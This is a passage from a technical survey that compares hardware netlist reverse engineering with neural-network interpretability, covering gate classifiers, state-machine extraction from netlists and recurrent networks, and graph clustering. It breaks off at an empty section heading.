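The second candidate is an algorithm for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks trained on this task place each number a on a circle, at an angle of x = 2πfa/n. Here n is the number of hours, and the frequency f is how many times the numbers go around the circle. For the second number, b, the angle is y = 2πfb/n. According to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a network that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023 adds the two angles using trigonometric identities, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It does this for several frequencies in parallel and compares the results with every possible answer. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues reported in the same year that some networks use another algorithm, called Pizza, which adds the two points instead of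 the angles:

```
Clock:  (cos(x + y),     sin(x + y))
Pizza:  (cos x + cos y,  sin x + sin y)
```

On a 12-hour clock with f = 1, the numbers 9 and 5 have angles of 270° and 150°. The Clock adds them to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The Pizza point lies in the direction halfway between them, at 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°. But if the two numbers are opposite each other, like 9 and 3, their points cancel out and the network has to rely on another frequency.

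A library would be much less useful if networks trained on the same simple task could learn unrelated algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm. They downloaded trained Clock and Pizza networks from the earlier study and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, as the Pizza formula predicts. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". In networks that receive the two numbers side by side, they found a torus instead, though the disc is a projection of the torus. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, published ten months later, still describes Nanda's network as a Clock, so researchers don't yet agree on what this library entry should contain.

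### Do the same mechanisms recur?

Some mechanisms recur across very different language models. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied how six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, choose between "is" and "are". In each model, a single direction in the activations largely controlled the choice, and reversing it reversed the model's preference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists other examples, including successor heads, which map an item in a sequence to the next item and appear in several model families.

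It also lists evidence on the other side, from a task in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". Models of different sizes in the Pythia family use consistent network circuits for this task, but different prompt templates lead to different circuits within a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a network circuit found on one variant of a task often fails on another. The hardware standard requires a match for all X, so such a circuit would not match the task.

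Even when a mechanism recurs, its location can change. Xu trained a small model to retrieve a code word from a text, repeating the training six times from different random starting points. The model learned the task every time, but with different heads. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found all five induction heads of a model with an unusual attention design in a single layer, whereas earlier studies had found them spread over several. A library could still work, since an adder can also be anywhere on a chip, but its entries would have to describe behaviour instead of position.

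It is also unclear how large a library entry should be. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, with circuits made of individual neurons. The component circuits were consistent across examples of a task, but disabling one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as disabling that task's own circuit. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but changed from example to example. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that some individual neurons recur across separately trained models, so small entries may still be possible. But the integer program's rule that each gate belongs to at most one module would fit poorly with components that many tasks share.

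### Rotated and approximate copies

Schiffman uses three small transformers, trained to predict the same random process, to demonstrate another difficulty. Each came close to the best possible accuracy and needed only three of its 64 dimensions for the task, but their weights had almost nothing in common. The three-dimensional spaces they used were nearly at right angles to one another, yet after a suitable change of coordinates, the activations in those spaces had a correlation of about 0.99.

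This can happen because a network's layers only have to agree with one another on the coordinates they use. If one layer computes h = Ax and the next computes y = Bh, then for any invertible matrix R, another network can compute the same y with different weights:

```
h′ = (RA)x
y  = (BR⁻¹)h′
```

ReLU removes much of this freedom for the neurons themselves, because rotating their activations before ReLU gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. The activations that pass between layers can still be rotated. In hardware, the corresponding freedom is the order of the wires and which of them are inverted. The number of such arrangements is enormous but finite, whereas there are infinitely many rotations.

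Signatures can help here, as they do with the order of inputs in hardware. Schiffman fits a matrix that describes how a network's internal state changes from one step to the next, and examines its eigenvalues, which are the same in any coordinates. In modular addition, adding 1 turns the circle by 2πf/n, and this angle can be calculated from the eigenvalues. Three networks trained on addition modulo 53 all used rotations, but at different frequencies f. A library entry would therefore have to leave f open, much as Gascón and colleagues leave the order of the inputs open in their templates. Such signatures work only for steps that a matrix describes well.

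Matches in neural networks are also approximate, so their boundaries depend on the researcher's threshold. In Pythia 1B, Xu's threshold of 50 selects three heads, which account for 94% of the measured effect. Lowering the threshold to 30 selects six heads and captures the rest of the effect.

Redundancy makes it harder still to confirm a match. When Schiffman trained the modular addition networks ten times longer, the networks spread the computation over nearly all of the 26 possible frequencies. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed before the networks failed rose sharply. A researcher could find a complete working copy of the algorithm in such a network and disable it, and the network could still add correctly.

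## Classifying gates with graph neural networks, and models that read other models

Library searches require an exact match, either of the gates or of the function. Trained classifiers instead learn from labelled examples what the gates of an adder tend to look like, so they may recognise an adder that no library contains. Xu, Franck and Pagliarini (2026), in *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques*, trace the field's move from manual and structural analysis towards graph theory and machine learning. Interpretability researchers have also trained models to read other models, but with far fewer labelled examples.

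### How a graph neural network labels a gate

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, and here the gates are the nodes and the wires are the edges. *GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) first describes each gate with a list of numbers covering its connections to the circuit's inputs and outputs, how many wires enter and leave it, and how many gates of each type lie within two steps.

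The network then updates every gate's list in rounds, using the lists of the gates next to it. This is called message passing. Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo (2021), in *ReIGNN*, use a simple version that takes an average:

```
h_v[0] = x_v
h_v[k] = ReLU( W[k] · mean of h_v[k−1] and every neighbour's h_u[k−1] )
```

Here x_v is the initial list for gate v, h_v[k] is its list after round k, and W[k] is a weight matrix learned in training. Every gate uses the same W[k], so a network trained on small netlists can also run on large ones.

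The 4-bit adder shows what the rounds achieve. Suppose the only attribute is 1 for an XOR gate and 0 for anything else, and W is simply 1. Column 1 has two AND gates, `n08` and `n31`, which both start at 0. After one round they differ:

```
n31:  itself 0, n17 (XOR) 1, n14 (AND) 0, n05 (OR) 0   →  1/4
n08:  itself 0, n05 (OR) 0                             →  0
```

In the same round, `n05` rises to 1/5 because it feeds an XOR gate in the next column. This raises `n08` to 1/10 in the second round, even though the XOR gate is two steps away.

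After the last round, a classifier turns each gate's list into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The gate gets the most probable label. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the known labels and adjusts all the weights.

Alrahis and colleagues' program, GNN-RE, takes a weighted average over each gate's neighbours and calculates how much each neighbour should count. To test whether message passing helps, they gave the same initial attributes to a standard classifier that labelled each gate separately. It labelled 81.4% of gates correctly, compared with 98.9% for GNN-RE. Wider neighbourhoods did not always help. When each gate's representation included information from gates up to four steps away, small pieces of control logic became harder to recognise because their representations grew similar to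 those of the adders and multipliers around them.

### Predicting the operation a gate belongs to

The 98.9% comes from a set of 37 designs with 104,727 gates, in which adders, multipliers, subtractors, comparators and control logic are connected in various ways. GNN-RE was trained on most of these designs and tested on 6,538 gates from designs left out of training. It was not given module boundaries, so its labels also had to show where one module ended and the next began.

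In a separate test on single modules, GNN-RE trained on widths of 2, 4, 32 and 64 bits, and the test circuits included a 128-bit adder and the benchmark multiplier C6288. It labelled 89% of C6288's gates as multiplier gates and 11% as adder gates. The errors are understandable because C6288 is a grid of adder cells. Across all the tests, 40% of the mistakes were multiplier gates labelled as adder gates.

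Alrahis and colleagues also left one adder design at a time out of the training set. GNN-RE still labelled 99.6% of the gates correctly when the missing design was an adder that passes its carry from column to column, and 87.3% when it was a faster adder that lets carries skip over blocks of columns.

These results depend on favourable conditions. Alrahis and colleagues used the same synthesis tool and the same 65-nanometre gate library for every circuit they synthesized, for both training and testing. They also assume that the analyst has a high-level description of what the target does and can use it to build a suitable training set. The classifier must assign every gate to one of five classes, so it would mislabel a gate from a divider, which has no class of its own.

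A more serious objection, from Karadağ and colleagues, is that GNN-RE was tested on unoptimized netlists, in which synthesis has not merged logic across module boundaries. Each module keeps its own gates, which makes the boundaries much easier to find. Karadağ and colleagues also could not reproduce GNN-RE's key results from its published files. They attribute such failures mainly to missing netlists, data or scoring tools, so this is not evidence that the results are wrong.

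The netlists are unrealistic partly because of how researchers make labels. If synthesis merges the last gate of an adder with the first gate of a comparator, the merged gate has no single correct label. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026), which uses GNN-RE's design, describes the usual way to avoid this. Researchers keep the module boundaries during synthesis, record which module each gate belongs to, and then flatten the netlist. Synthesis can produce any number of labels this way, but they are least ambiguous when the modules are more clearly separated than in real netlists.

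### Small changes to the circuit

Zhao and Shamsi (2022), in *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting*, measured how much a classifier suffers when the gates change but the function does not. They generated 2,590 designs by connecting operators at random, trained a graph neural network on them, and then rewrote some of the gates using rules like this one:

```
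AND(a, b)  =  NOR(NOT a, NOT b)
```

A clean-up step then removed spare inverters or merged them into neighbouring gates. The network chose between six operators, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The table shows the percentage of gates it labelled correctly when trained only on the original circuits:

| Gates selected for rewriting | With GNN-RE's attributes | With signal probability added |
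|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 87.1 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 86.6 |
| 20% | 70.6 | 78.3 |
| 40% | 57.1 | 65.4 |
| 90% | 42.5 | 48.9 |

Signal probability is how often a wire carries a 1 when the circuit's inputs are random. An AND gate with independent random inputs outputs 1 a quarter of the time, and so does its replacement. Adding this one functional attribute made the classifier more robust, and training on rewritten circuits helped even more. An equivalence check would not be affected by the rewriting at all. (Zhao and Shamsi used a simpler network than GNN-RE, so these are not GNN-RE's own scores.)

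Approximate circuits change the function as well. Designers use them to save space and energy where small errors don't matter, such as in image processing. One such adder replaces the lowest columns with OR gates and drops their carries. If two of four columns are replaced this way, 5 + 6 still gives 11, but 5 + 5 gives 9. This adder would fail a check that requires the right sum for every input.

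*AppGNN* (Bücher, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) found that GNN-RE labelled about 98% of the gates in exact adders correctly, but only 53.8% in 214 approximate adders produced by an evolutionary algorithm. On some approximate adders it got every gate wrong. The paper's own program, also called AppGNN, trains on exact circuits plus 35 altered ones. These are exact adders of 8 to 16 bits from which it has deleted randomly chosen gates or outputs, along with the logic that serves only them. This raised accuracy on the evolved adders to about 81%, but on evolved multipliers AppGNN did 14 percentage points worse than GNN-RE.

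Training on real approximate adders worked better than training on imitations. When Bücher and colleagues added one simple family of approximate adders to GNN-RE's training set, its score on the evolved adders rose to 89.6%, even though the two kinds of adder come from quite different methods. All the circuits again came from one synthesis tool, set to minimize area, and one 14-nanometre library, so the test covers new kinds of adder but not new synthesis settings.

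### Separating control from data

ReIGNN applies the same technique to flip-flops. It tries to distinguish the few that hold the control logic's state from the many that hold data. The attributes it uses include two measures of how central a flip-flop is in the netlist, because control logic sends signals throughout the design.

Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues used ten designs, including an AES encryption circuit and parts of two processors, and synthesized each under four sets of constraints. They trained ReIGNN on nine designs and tested it on all four versions of the tenth, repeating this until every design had been tested. This is a fair test of whether ReIGNN can handle an unfamiliar design, but a weaker test of unfamiliar synthesis conditions, because the tool, the 45-nanometre library and the four kinds of constraint were the same throughout.

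ReIGNN is scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of state registers found and the share of data flip-flops correctly labelled. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because only 15 of the AES circuit's 2,994 flip-flops are state registers, so a program that labelled every flip-flop as data would be 99.5% accurate. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%. ReIGNN's balanced accuracy averaged 94.7% on designs that use one flip-flop per control state and 97.9% on versions that store the state as a binary number.

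A classifier with high balanced accuracy can still produce many false positives. On the AES circuit, ReIGNN found 14 or 15 of the 15 state registers, depending on the version, but also flagged 9 to 11 data flip-flops. About four in ten of its suggestions were wrong. An older method that compares fan-in cones wrongly flagged 55 to 71 data flip-flops at its best settings.

Some of ReIGNN's success comes from a rule applied after the network makes its predictions. A state register must be able to influence its own next value, so the program rejects any candidate that isn't part of a feedback loop. This raised balanced accuracy from 63% to 95.3% on one small design, but it barely helped on a serial-port controller, where the network had labelled the counters as control. Counters also feed back into themselves, so they passed the check, and the final score was 74.6%.

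A newer program, *RELIC-GNN* (2025), handles netlists with millions of gates. It found every state register in its tests, but only 30.5% of the flip-flops it flagged were state registers. This tradeoff suits some analysts, because a missed state register can make the recovered state machine wrong, while extra flip-flops mostly slow the recovery.

### Language models that read netlists

Unlike a classifier, which can only assign labels, a language model can write out what the circuit computes. *RTLREX* describes an earlier system, GenEDA, that combines the two approaches. A circuit encoder converts the netlist into a form that a language model can use to write RTL. GenEDA's developers tested this RTL only by simulation.

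RTLREX instead gives the language model tools to trace fan-in cones, simulate chosen inputs, fit arithmetic formulas and request an equivalence check. In one contest circuit, automatic fitting failed and the model's first attempts at RTL were wrong. It then simulated the circuit with two of the inputs adding up to 511, and again with them adding up to 512. The first sum contributed 511 to the output, but the second contributed −512, which is how a signed 10-bit number overflows. The model rewrote the intermediate sum as a signed 10-bit number, and the new version passed the equivalence check. RTLREX recovered equivalent RTL for all 30 netlists in the contest set, none of which needed flip-flops.

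Test circuits are also a concern with language models, which may have seen a public benchmark's original RTL during training. Efe and colleagues removed all names, blocked web access, and altered three public designs so that they no longer behaved like the originals. They also declared five fresh designs before the final runs, two of them unpublished. On these five, dividing the netlist still worked better than providing it whole for all three models tested.

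Both systems accept an answer only after proving it correct. Labels therefore matter much less, because the recovered RTL can be checked against the netlist itself. If one of Efe and colleagues' agents fails to rewrite a piece correctly, the system keeps the original gates.

### Recovering programs from transformer weights

A trained neural network comes with no RTL from which to label its neurons. Researchers can get around this by starting from a program. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used Tracr, a compiler that converts short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This gave them a large set of programs paired with weights, on which they trained a second model to write the program from the weights. It reproduced the program exactly in more than 30% of test cases, and more than 70% of its answers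 computed the same function as the original. Langosco and colleagues trained a similar model in the same year.

Training a reader on compiled transformers is the closest counterpart to training on synthesized netlists, but the training examples differ more from the real targets. A synthesized netlist is the same kind of object as a netlist from a chip, and similar tools make both. Tracr's weights are unusually orderly, with a separate set of dimensions for each variable, while a trained network may use rotated coordinates and superposition. Zhao and Shamsi's classifier lost a third of its accuracy when they rewrote 40% of the gates with little more than inverters, and the changes from compiled to trained transformers would be much bigger.

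Training on altered examples, which worked for netlists, could close some of this gap. A researcher could apply random rotations to compiled weights and keep the program as the label. Superposition is harder to imitate because nobody knows exactly what form it takes in large models. Alterations also would not help with a mechanism that none of the training programs contains.

### Translating activations into text

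Another approach is to read a network's activations instead of its weights. Researchers have some labels for this, because they know what text the network was processing. If the prompt mentions Dallas, for instance, they can train a reader model to report Dallas from the activations. But they usually want to learn what the network worked out and did not write down, and they have no labels for that.

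The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not need labels. They resemble sparse autoencoders, but their intermediate step is a written description instead of a list of feature strengths. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

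A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but not that its plain meaning is correct. The two models could come to use a word in a way that helps reconstruction but misleads a human reader, or the description could include false details that barely affect the reconstruction. No solver can check a sentence like "the model is planning to rhyme", so researchers need other evidence, such as whether changing the activation changes the model's behaviour as the sentence implies.

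Anthropic is nevertheless relying more on such tools. In his December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Jack Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is starting to base monitors for its deployed models on these tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

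## Recovering state machines from netlists and automata from recurrent networks

A classifier like ReIGNN, by Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, can identify the flip-flops that hold a chip's control state. To understand what the control logic does, an analyst must also recover the finite-state machine that those flip-flops implement. A finite-state machine has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a transition function that gives the next state for each combination of current state and inputs. Its outputs depend only on the current state in a Moore machine, and on both the current state and the inputs in a Mealy machine.

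Recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, also carry a state from each step to the next. Researchers have extracted state machines from them since the 1990s.

### Three states in two flip-flops

Suppose a small controller drives the `load` signal of the 4-bit adder's register. When its input `go` becomes 1, it should load one sum and then wait until `go` returns to 0. It needs three states, Idle, Load and Done, which two flip-flops can store as 00, 01 and 10. After synthesis, the controller might look like this:

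```
next q1 = q0 OR (q1 AND go)
next q0 = go AND NOT q1 AND NOT q0
load    = q0
```

The analyst starts from the reset state, 00, tries both values of `go`, and repeats this for every new state that turns up:

| State (q1 q0) | Next state if go = 0 | Next state if go = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 |
| 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 00 | 10 |

The graph has three states because the code 11 never appears. It shows that the register loads only once, however long `go` stays at 1, which is hard to see from the equations.

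Designers can also use one-hot encoding, with one flip-flop per state (three here), or a Gray code, in which consecutive states differ in a single bit. The graph has the same shape in each case. Fyrbiak, Wallat and colleagues (2018), in *On the Difficulty of FSM-based Hardware Obfuscation*, note that the encoding is also a clue, since a Gray code suggests that the designers wanted to save power.

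### Finding the state flip-flops

In a real netlist, the analyst first has to find q1 and q0 among thousands of other flip-flops. The oldest cue is feedback from a flip-flop's output to its own input, which Kenneth McElvain's 2001 patent on extracting state machines relied on and ReIGNN also checks for. But feedback alone doesn't identify state flip-flops, because the adder's register `total` also feeds back into itself so that it can keep its old value.

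In *A highly efficient method for extracting FSMs from flattened gate-level netlist*, Shi, Ting and colleagues (2010) therefore also required a state flip-flop to influence a control signal, such as the select input of a multiplexer. This requirement keeps q0, which drives `load`, and q1, which influences q0, but rules out `total`. They also grouped flip-flops by enable signal and by strongly connected component, a largest possible set in which every member can reach every other. Here, q1 and q0 form such a set.

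Fyrbiak and colleagues combine several of these cues. Their program groups flip-flops by clock, enable and reset signals, splits the groups by strongly connected component, and discards flip-flops without a feedback path through ordinary gates. It then checks that the remaining flip-flops influence one another and affect logic outside the loop. On an FPGA, lookup tables hide the multiplexers, so the program simplifies each output function and counts how many of its terms a state bit affects.

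A different cue is unusual logic. The word-grouping program REWIND grew out of an earlier one called RELIC, which looks for flip-flops whose fan-in cones are *unlike* the others. Meade, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*, convert the netlist to AND, OR and NOT gates and compare the logic behind each pair of flip-flops. If the last gates differ in type, the score is 0. Otherwise, the program compares their inputs in the same way, pairs up as many similar inputs as it can, and calculates:

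```
score = pairs of similar inputs / larger number of inputs
```

The logic for q1 ends in an OR gate and the logic for q0 in an AND gate, so they score 0. Bits 2 and 3 of `total` have matching logic and score 1, which marks them as data.

RELIC found all the control registers in an 8051 microcontroller, but it flagged 63 of the 578 flip-flops. On a serial-port circuit, it flagged about a third of the flip-flops, though only a tenth held control state. Meade and colleagues think this happened because the circuit consists of two independent modules, which can make unrelated flip-flops look similar. fastRELIC, a 2019 program by Brunner, Baehr and Sigl, makes fewer comparisons than RELIC because it compares each flip-flop with one member of each existing group. It also requires a feedback path.

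False positives add up on a large chip. The largest test that *RELIC-GNN* reports used a cryptographic circuit with 113,432 flip-flops. The program left the analyst with about 1,700 candidates, including all ten flip-flops that hold control state.

### Enumerating the states

Once the state flip-flops are known, a program can build the state graph with the same search as in the small example. *Netlist Reverse Engineering for High-Level Functionality Reconstruction* (Meade, Zhang and Jin, 2016) introduced REFSM, a tool that does this. With |S| states and i input bits, trying every input takes up to |S| · 2ⁱ evaluations. Fyrbiak and colleagues speed up each evaluation with binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent Boolean functions, but still try every input combination. They also discard candidates that step through a fixed series of states regardless of their inputs, because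 these are probably counters.

*Improving FSM State Enumeration Performance for Hardware Security with RECUT and REFSM-SAT* (Geist, Meade and colleagues, 2023) presents REFSM-SAT, a program that finds a state's successors without listing the inputs. It turns the gates into constraints, fixes the current state, and uses a satisfiability solver to find any next state that fits. For the state 10 in the small controller, the solver might return 00. The program then excludes 00 and runs the solver again, which returns 10. With both excluded, no solution remains, so the state 10 has exactly two successors. The number of solver runs depends on the number of successors, not on how many input combinations lead to each.

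For the processor ibex, where an average transition has 5.6 million input conditions, this reduced the running time from 36 minutes to 0.31 seconds. On another processor, REFSM had not finished after four days, while REFSM-SAT took less than a second. The solver isn't always faster, and on one benchmark the running time increased from 0.09 to 13.8 seconds. It also finds which states can follow one another but not all the inputs that cause each transition, so the graph would show that Done can lead to Idle, but not that `go` has to be 0.

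A companion program, RECUT, first removes everything outside the fan-in cones of the state flip-flops. On the 8051, this left 857 of 10,408 gates and cut REFSM's running time from 14.5 to 0.15 seconds. Both programs let all other flip-flops take any value. If some combinations of those values never occur in the working chip, the graph can include transitions that never happen.

Once analysts have the graph, they can also alter the machine. *Highway to HAL* (2019) includes a case study that completely changes a state machine's behaviour and generates a modified netlist. The paper also notes that computation time grows quickly with the size of the state register and the complexity of its feedback logic.

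### When control and data share a loop

The search for loops relies on a state machine forming a small loop of its own, but a control unit often waits for a result from the data it controls. A path then runs from the state flip-flops through the data registers and back, so they all belong to one strongly connected component.

Brunner (2024), in *New Perspectives on Sequential Reverse Engineering and Obfuscation*, measured this on 22 designs with one state machine each. The loop and the true set of state flip-flops were identical in eight of them. These are some of the others, with one exact match for comparison:

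| Design | All flip-flops | State flip-flops | Flip-flops in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpio | 51 | 11 | 11 |
| b09 | 28 | 2 | 19 |
| b12 | 119 | 5 | 101 |
| mem_controller | 1,079 | 66 | 537 |
| cr_div | 4,172 | 4 | 2,060 |

The extra flip-flops greatly enlarge the state graph of the b09 benchmark. Its source code describes four states, but a method that selects a whole loop also included an 8-bit and a 9-bit data register and recovered a machine with 262,401 states. With fastRELIC's selection, the machine had 35 states, and an additional filter by Brunner reduced this to 21. All three graphs contain the correct behaviour, but only the smaller ones are of much use to a reader.

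Methods that rely on loops can also miss state flip-flops. One of Brunner's designs has a trap state that only a reset can leave. The flip-flop that marks this state doesn't influence the others, so it lies outside their loop. In another design, b11, the top state bit is 1 only in state 1000. States 1000 and 0000 both always lead to 0001, so the next state doesn't depend directly on the top bit, and synthesis removed the bit's direct feedback path.

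Neither approach is clearly better. Of 21 designs, fastRELIC did better than the loop method on six and worse on eleven. A result counts as better if it misses fewer state flip-flops or, when the misses are equal, wrongly includes fewer others. On the memory controller, fastRELIC missed 51 of the 66 state flip-flops and wrongly included 111 others, while the loop method missed none but wrongly included 471. With Brunner's strictest filter added, fastRELIC did better on five designs and worse on five. Designers can also exploit the features that such tools look for. Brunner's own protection scheme adds a decoy state machine with those features and redesigns the real one to lack them.

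Karadağ and colleagues warn that real designs often merge control and data into a single large loop. They cite the iPhone 7's Maggie chip, where one loop contains more than 5,000 gates. The analysts who studied it could not fully separate the state machines, so they simulated the netlist with signals recorded from a working phone and followed only the states the chip visited.

The mathematical definition leaves open which flip-flops count as state. A data register in the loop can be part of the state or an input to a smaller machine, and both descriptions are valid. Brunner chooses the flip-flops that hold the states named in the source code. Researchers can use Brunner's definition to score their methods, but an analyst with an unknown chip can only judge whether the recovered graph is small enough to make sense.

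### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, with the same weights at every step. Its update rule has the same form as a transition function:

```
state machine:      s[t] = δ(s[t−1], x[t])
simple network:     h[t] = tanh(W·h[t−1] + U·x[t] + b)
```

A recurrent network's architecture specifies which numbers carry the state, so researchers don't have to search for them as they would for state flip-flops in a netlist. They do have to decide which hidden states count as the same automaton state.

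Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the range of each neuron into q equal intervals, which splits the hidden state space of a network with N neurons into qᴺ cells. Their program starts at the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol, and treats every new cell it reaches as a new state, just as a program for netlists explores from the circuit's reset state. It then merges equivalent states to produce an automaton, here a state machine that accepts or rejects strings.

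If q is too small, a cell may be large enough to contain hidden states that respond differently to the same symbol. This cannot happen with two identical settings of a complete set of state flip-flops. If q is too large, one state splits into many. Omlin and Giles increased q until an automaton agreed with the training data, and preferred that one. For small languages, this could produce an automaton that classified new strings better than the network did. Such an automaton may describe the rule the network was meant to learn more accurately than it describes the network's behaviour.

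Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, start with coarse cells and split them only where necessary. They use L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from queries about whether particular strings belong to a language and whether its current guess is correct. Their program answers the first kind of query by running the network on the string. For the second, it compares the guess with a rough automaton made from the cells. When the two disagree on a string, the program runs the network on it. If the guess is wrong about the string, the string becomes a counterexample for L*. Otherwise, a cell contains hidden states that should be separate, and the program splits it.

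This method can find errors that ordinary testing misses. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on its training or test data, but the search soon found that it accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. For networks trained to recognise balanced brackets, the method produced larger and larger automata that handled deeper nesting. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so each one fits the task only up to some depth.

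Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, go on to recover code. They train the smallest recurrent network that can do a task and simplify its weights. The hidden states then often lie close to the points of a regular grid, which the method relabels with whole numbers or bits. This turns tables of the network's transitions into tables of integers, and a search for short formulas converts these into a Python program. The method produced correct code for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks that recurrent networks could learn, including 13 that the 2023 language model GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 solved 30 from examples of the tasks, so the two together solved 43.

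### State tracking without a step-by-step state

Transformers process all the tokens in a text in parallel, so they don't have a hidden state that passes from one token to the next in the same way. They can still compute what a state machine would do. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues show how a network with far fewer layers than input steps can do this. It can combine transitions before it knows which state they start from. For the small controller, a step with `go` = 1 followed by one with `go` = 0 gives:

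```
00 → 01 → 10
01 → 10 → 00
10 → 10 → 00
```

The network can store this as a single table (00→10, 01→00, 10→00). Combining tables in pairs covers eight steps in three rounds, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length of the sequence. A researcher who looks for the controller's state after each step may not find it, because the network never has to compute most of those states. Liu and colleagues also found that the shortcuts transformers learned in training were brittle on inputs unlike the training data, including longer ones.

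In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models that had to track objects through a series of swaps. Some models learned a mechanism like this pairwise combination. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then refined the answer.

State-space models, such as Mamba, update a state at every step. Their updates are linear in the old state, which makes training faster but limits what they can track. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that, assuming the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, common designs with a fixed number of layers cannot track arbitrary shuffles of five objects over arbitrarily long sequences. An ordinary recurrent network can do this with one layer.

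Some limits have simpler causes. A model can record whether it has seen an odd number of 1s by flipping the sign of one number:

```
h[t] = a·h[t−1]      a = −1 if the input is 1, and +1 if it is 0
```

Mamba restricts a to values between 0 and 1, so it cannot make this flip. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended the range down to −1, which let such models solve the task.

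### How exact the parallel is

A flip-flop returns its signal to a full 0 or 1 on every clock tick, so small electrical errors don't build up. A hidden state may not correct errors this way. If training sets a to −0.99 instead of −1 in the example above, h shrinks from 1 to 0.37 after a hundred 1s and to 0.007 after five hundred. An automaton with the two states "odd" and "even" describes this model well on short inputs, but on long ones the two states become almost indistinguishable. By contrast, a unit that flips by computing tanh(−3h) settles at about ±0.995, so it holds its state much like a flip-flop. A researcher can therefore test whether a hidden state is effectively discrete by nudging it and checking whether later steps bring it back.

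The two fields also differ in which stage is difficult. Once a hardware analyst has the correct state flip-flops, enumeration is exact and covers every input, though it can be slow. In a recurrent network, the state is easy to locate, but the analyst must decide how to divide it into discrete values. The extracted automaton may fail on an untested string, and unlike with a netlist, there is usually no practical way to prove that it matches the network for inputs of every length.

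Even so, this is the closest parallel so far for recurrent networks that do tasks with a limited number of states. Both fields recover the same mathematical object, a finite-state machine, and both can do it by exploring outwards from a known starting state. Words and supernodes, by comparison, share little beyond being groups.

The parallel is much weaker for transformers, the architecture used in most current language models, unless they write out their intermediate steps. A model that writes the current state as text and reads it back has a discrete state that anyone can inspect. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang et al., 2025) studied models that track states this way and found sets of neurons in the late MLP layers that corresponded to individual states.

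## Dividing a circuit or a network into clusters by its connections

A large chip may contain several processors, memories and encryption units. An analyst who wants to study one of these blocks, or cores, first has to find out which gates belong to it. One approach is to look for clusters, which are groups of gates with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the chip. This requires neither a library of components nor labelled examples.

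The approach assumes that connections are denser within a module than between modules. Baehr, Hepp and colleagues (2022) describe this idea as "form follows function" in *Open Source Hardware Design and Hardware Reverse Engineering*. Interpretability researchers have made the same assumption about trained networks, using weight sizes as connection strengths.

### Two scores for a split

Six nodes that form two triangles, joined by one edge, are enough to show how to score a split:

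```
1       5
| \   / |
|  3-4  |
| /   \ |
2       6
```

A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, and a group's volume is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Every edge here has weight 1, so each triangle has a volume of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The normalized cut, or n-cut, divides the weight of the edges leaving each group by the group's volume and adds up the results:

```
n-cut = Σ (weight of edges leaving the group / volume of the group)
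      = 1/7 + 1/7  =  2/7  ≈  0.29
```

A lower n-cut is better. Separating node 1 from the other five gives 2/2 + 2/12, or about 1.17. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connections that lead out of it, which is 1/7 for the two triangles.

Modularity compares the connections inside each group with the number expected by chance. If m is the total weight of all edges, then:

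```
Q = Σ [ weight inside the group / m  −  (volume of the group / 2m)² ]
  = 2 · [ 3/7 − (7/14)² ]  =  5/14  ≈  0.36
```

The squared term is the share of edges that would fall inside the group if someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random. Higher modularity is better, and separating node 1 gives −0.04. An analyst can also use modularity to choose the number of groups, since putting everything in one group scores only 0. That same grouping gets the best possible n-cut, 0, so an analyst using n-cut has to fix the number of groups beforehand.

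### Spectral clustering

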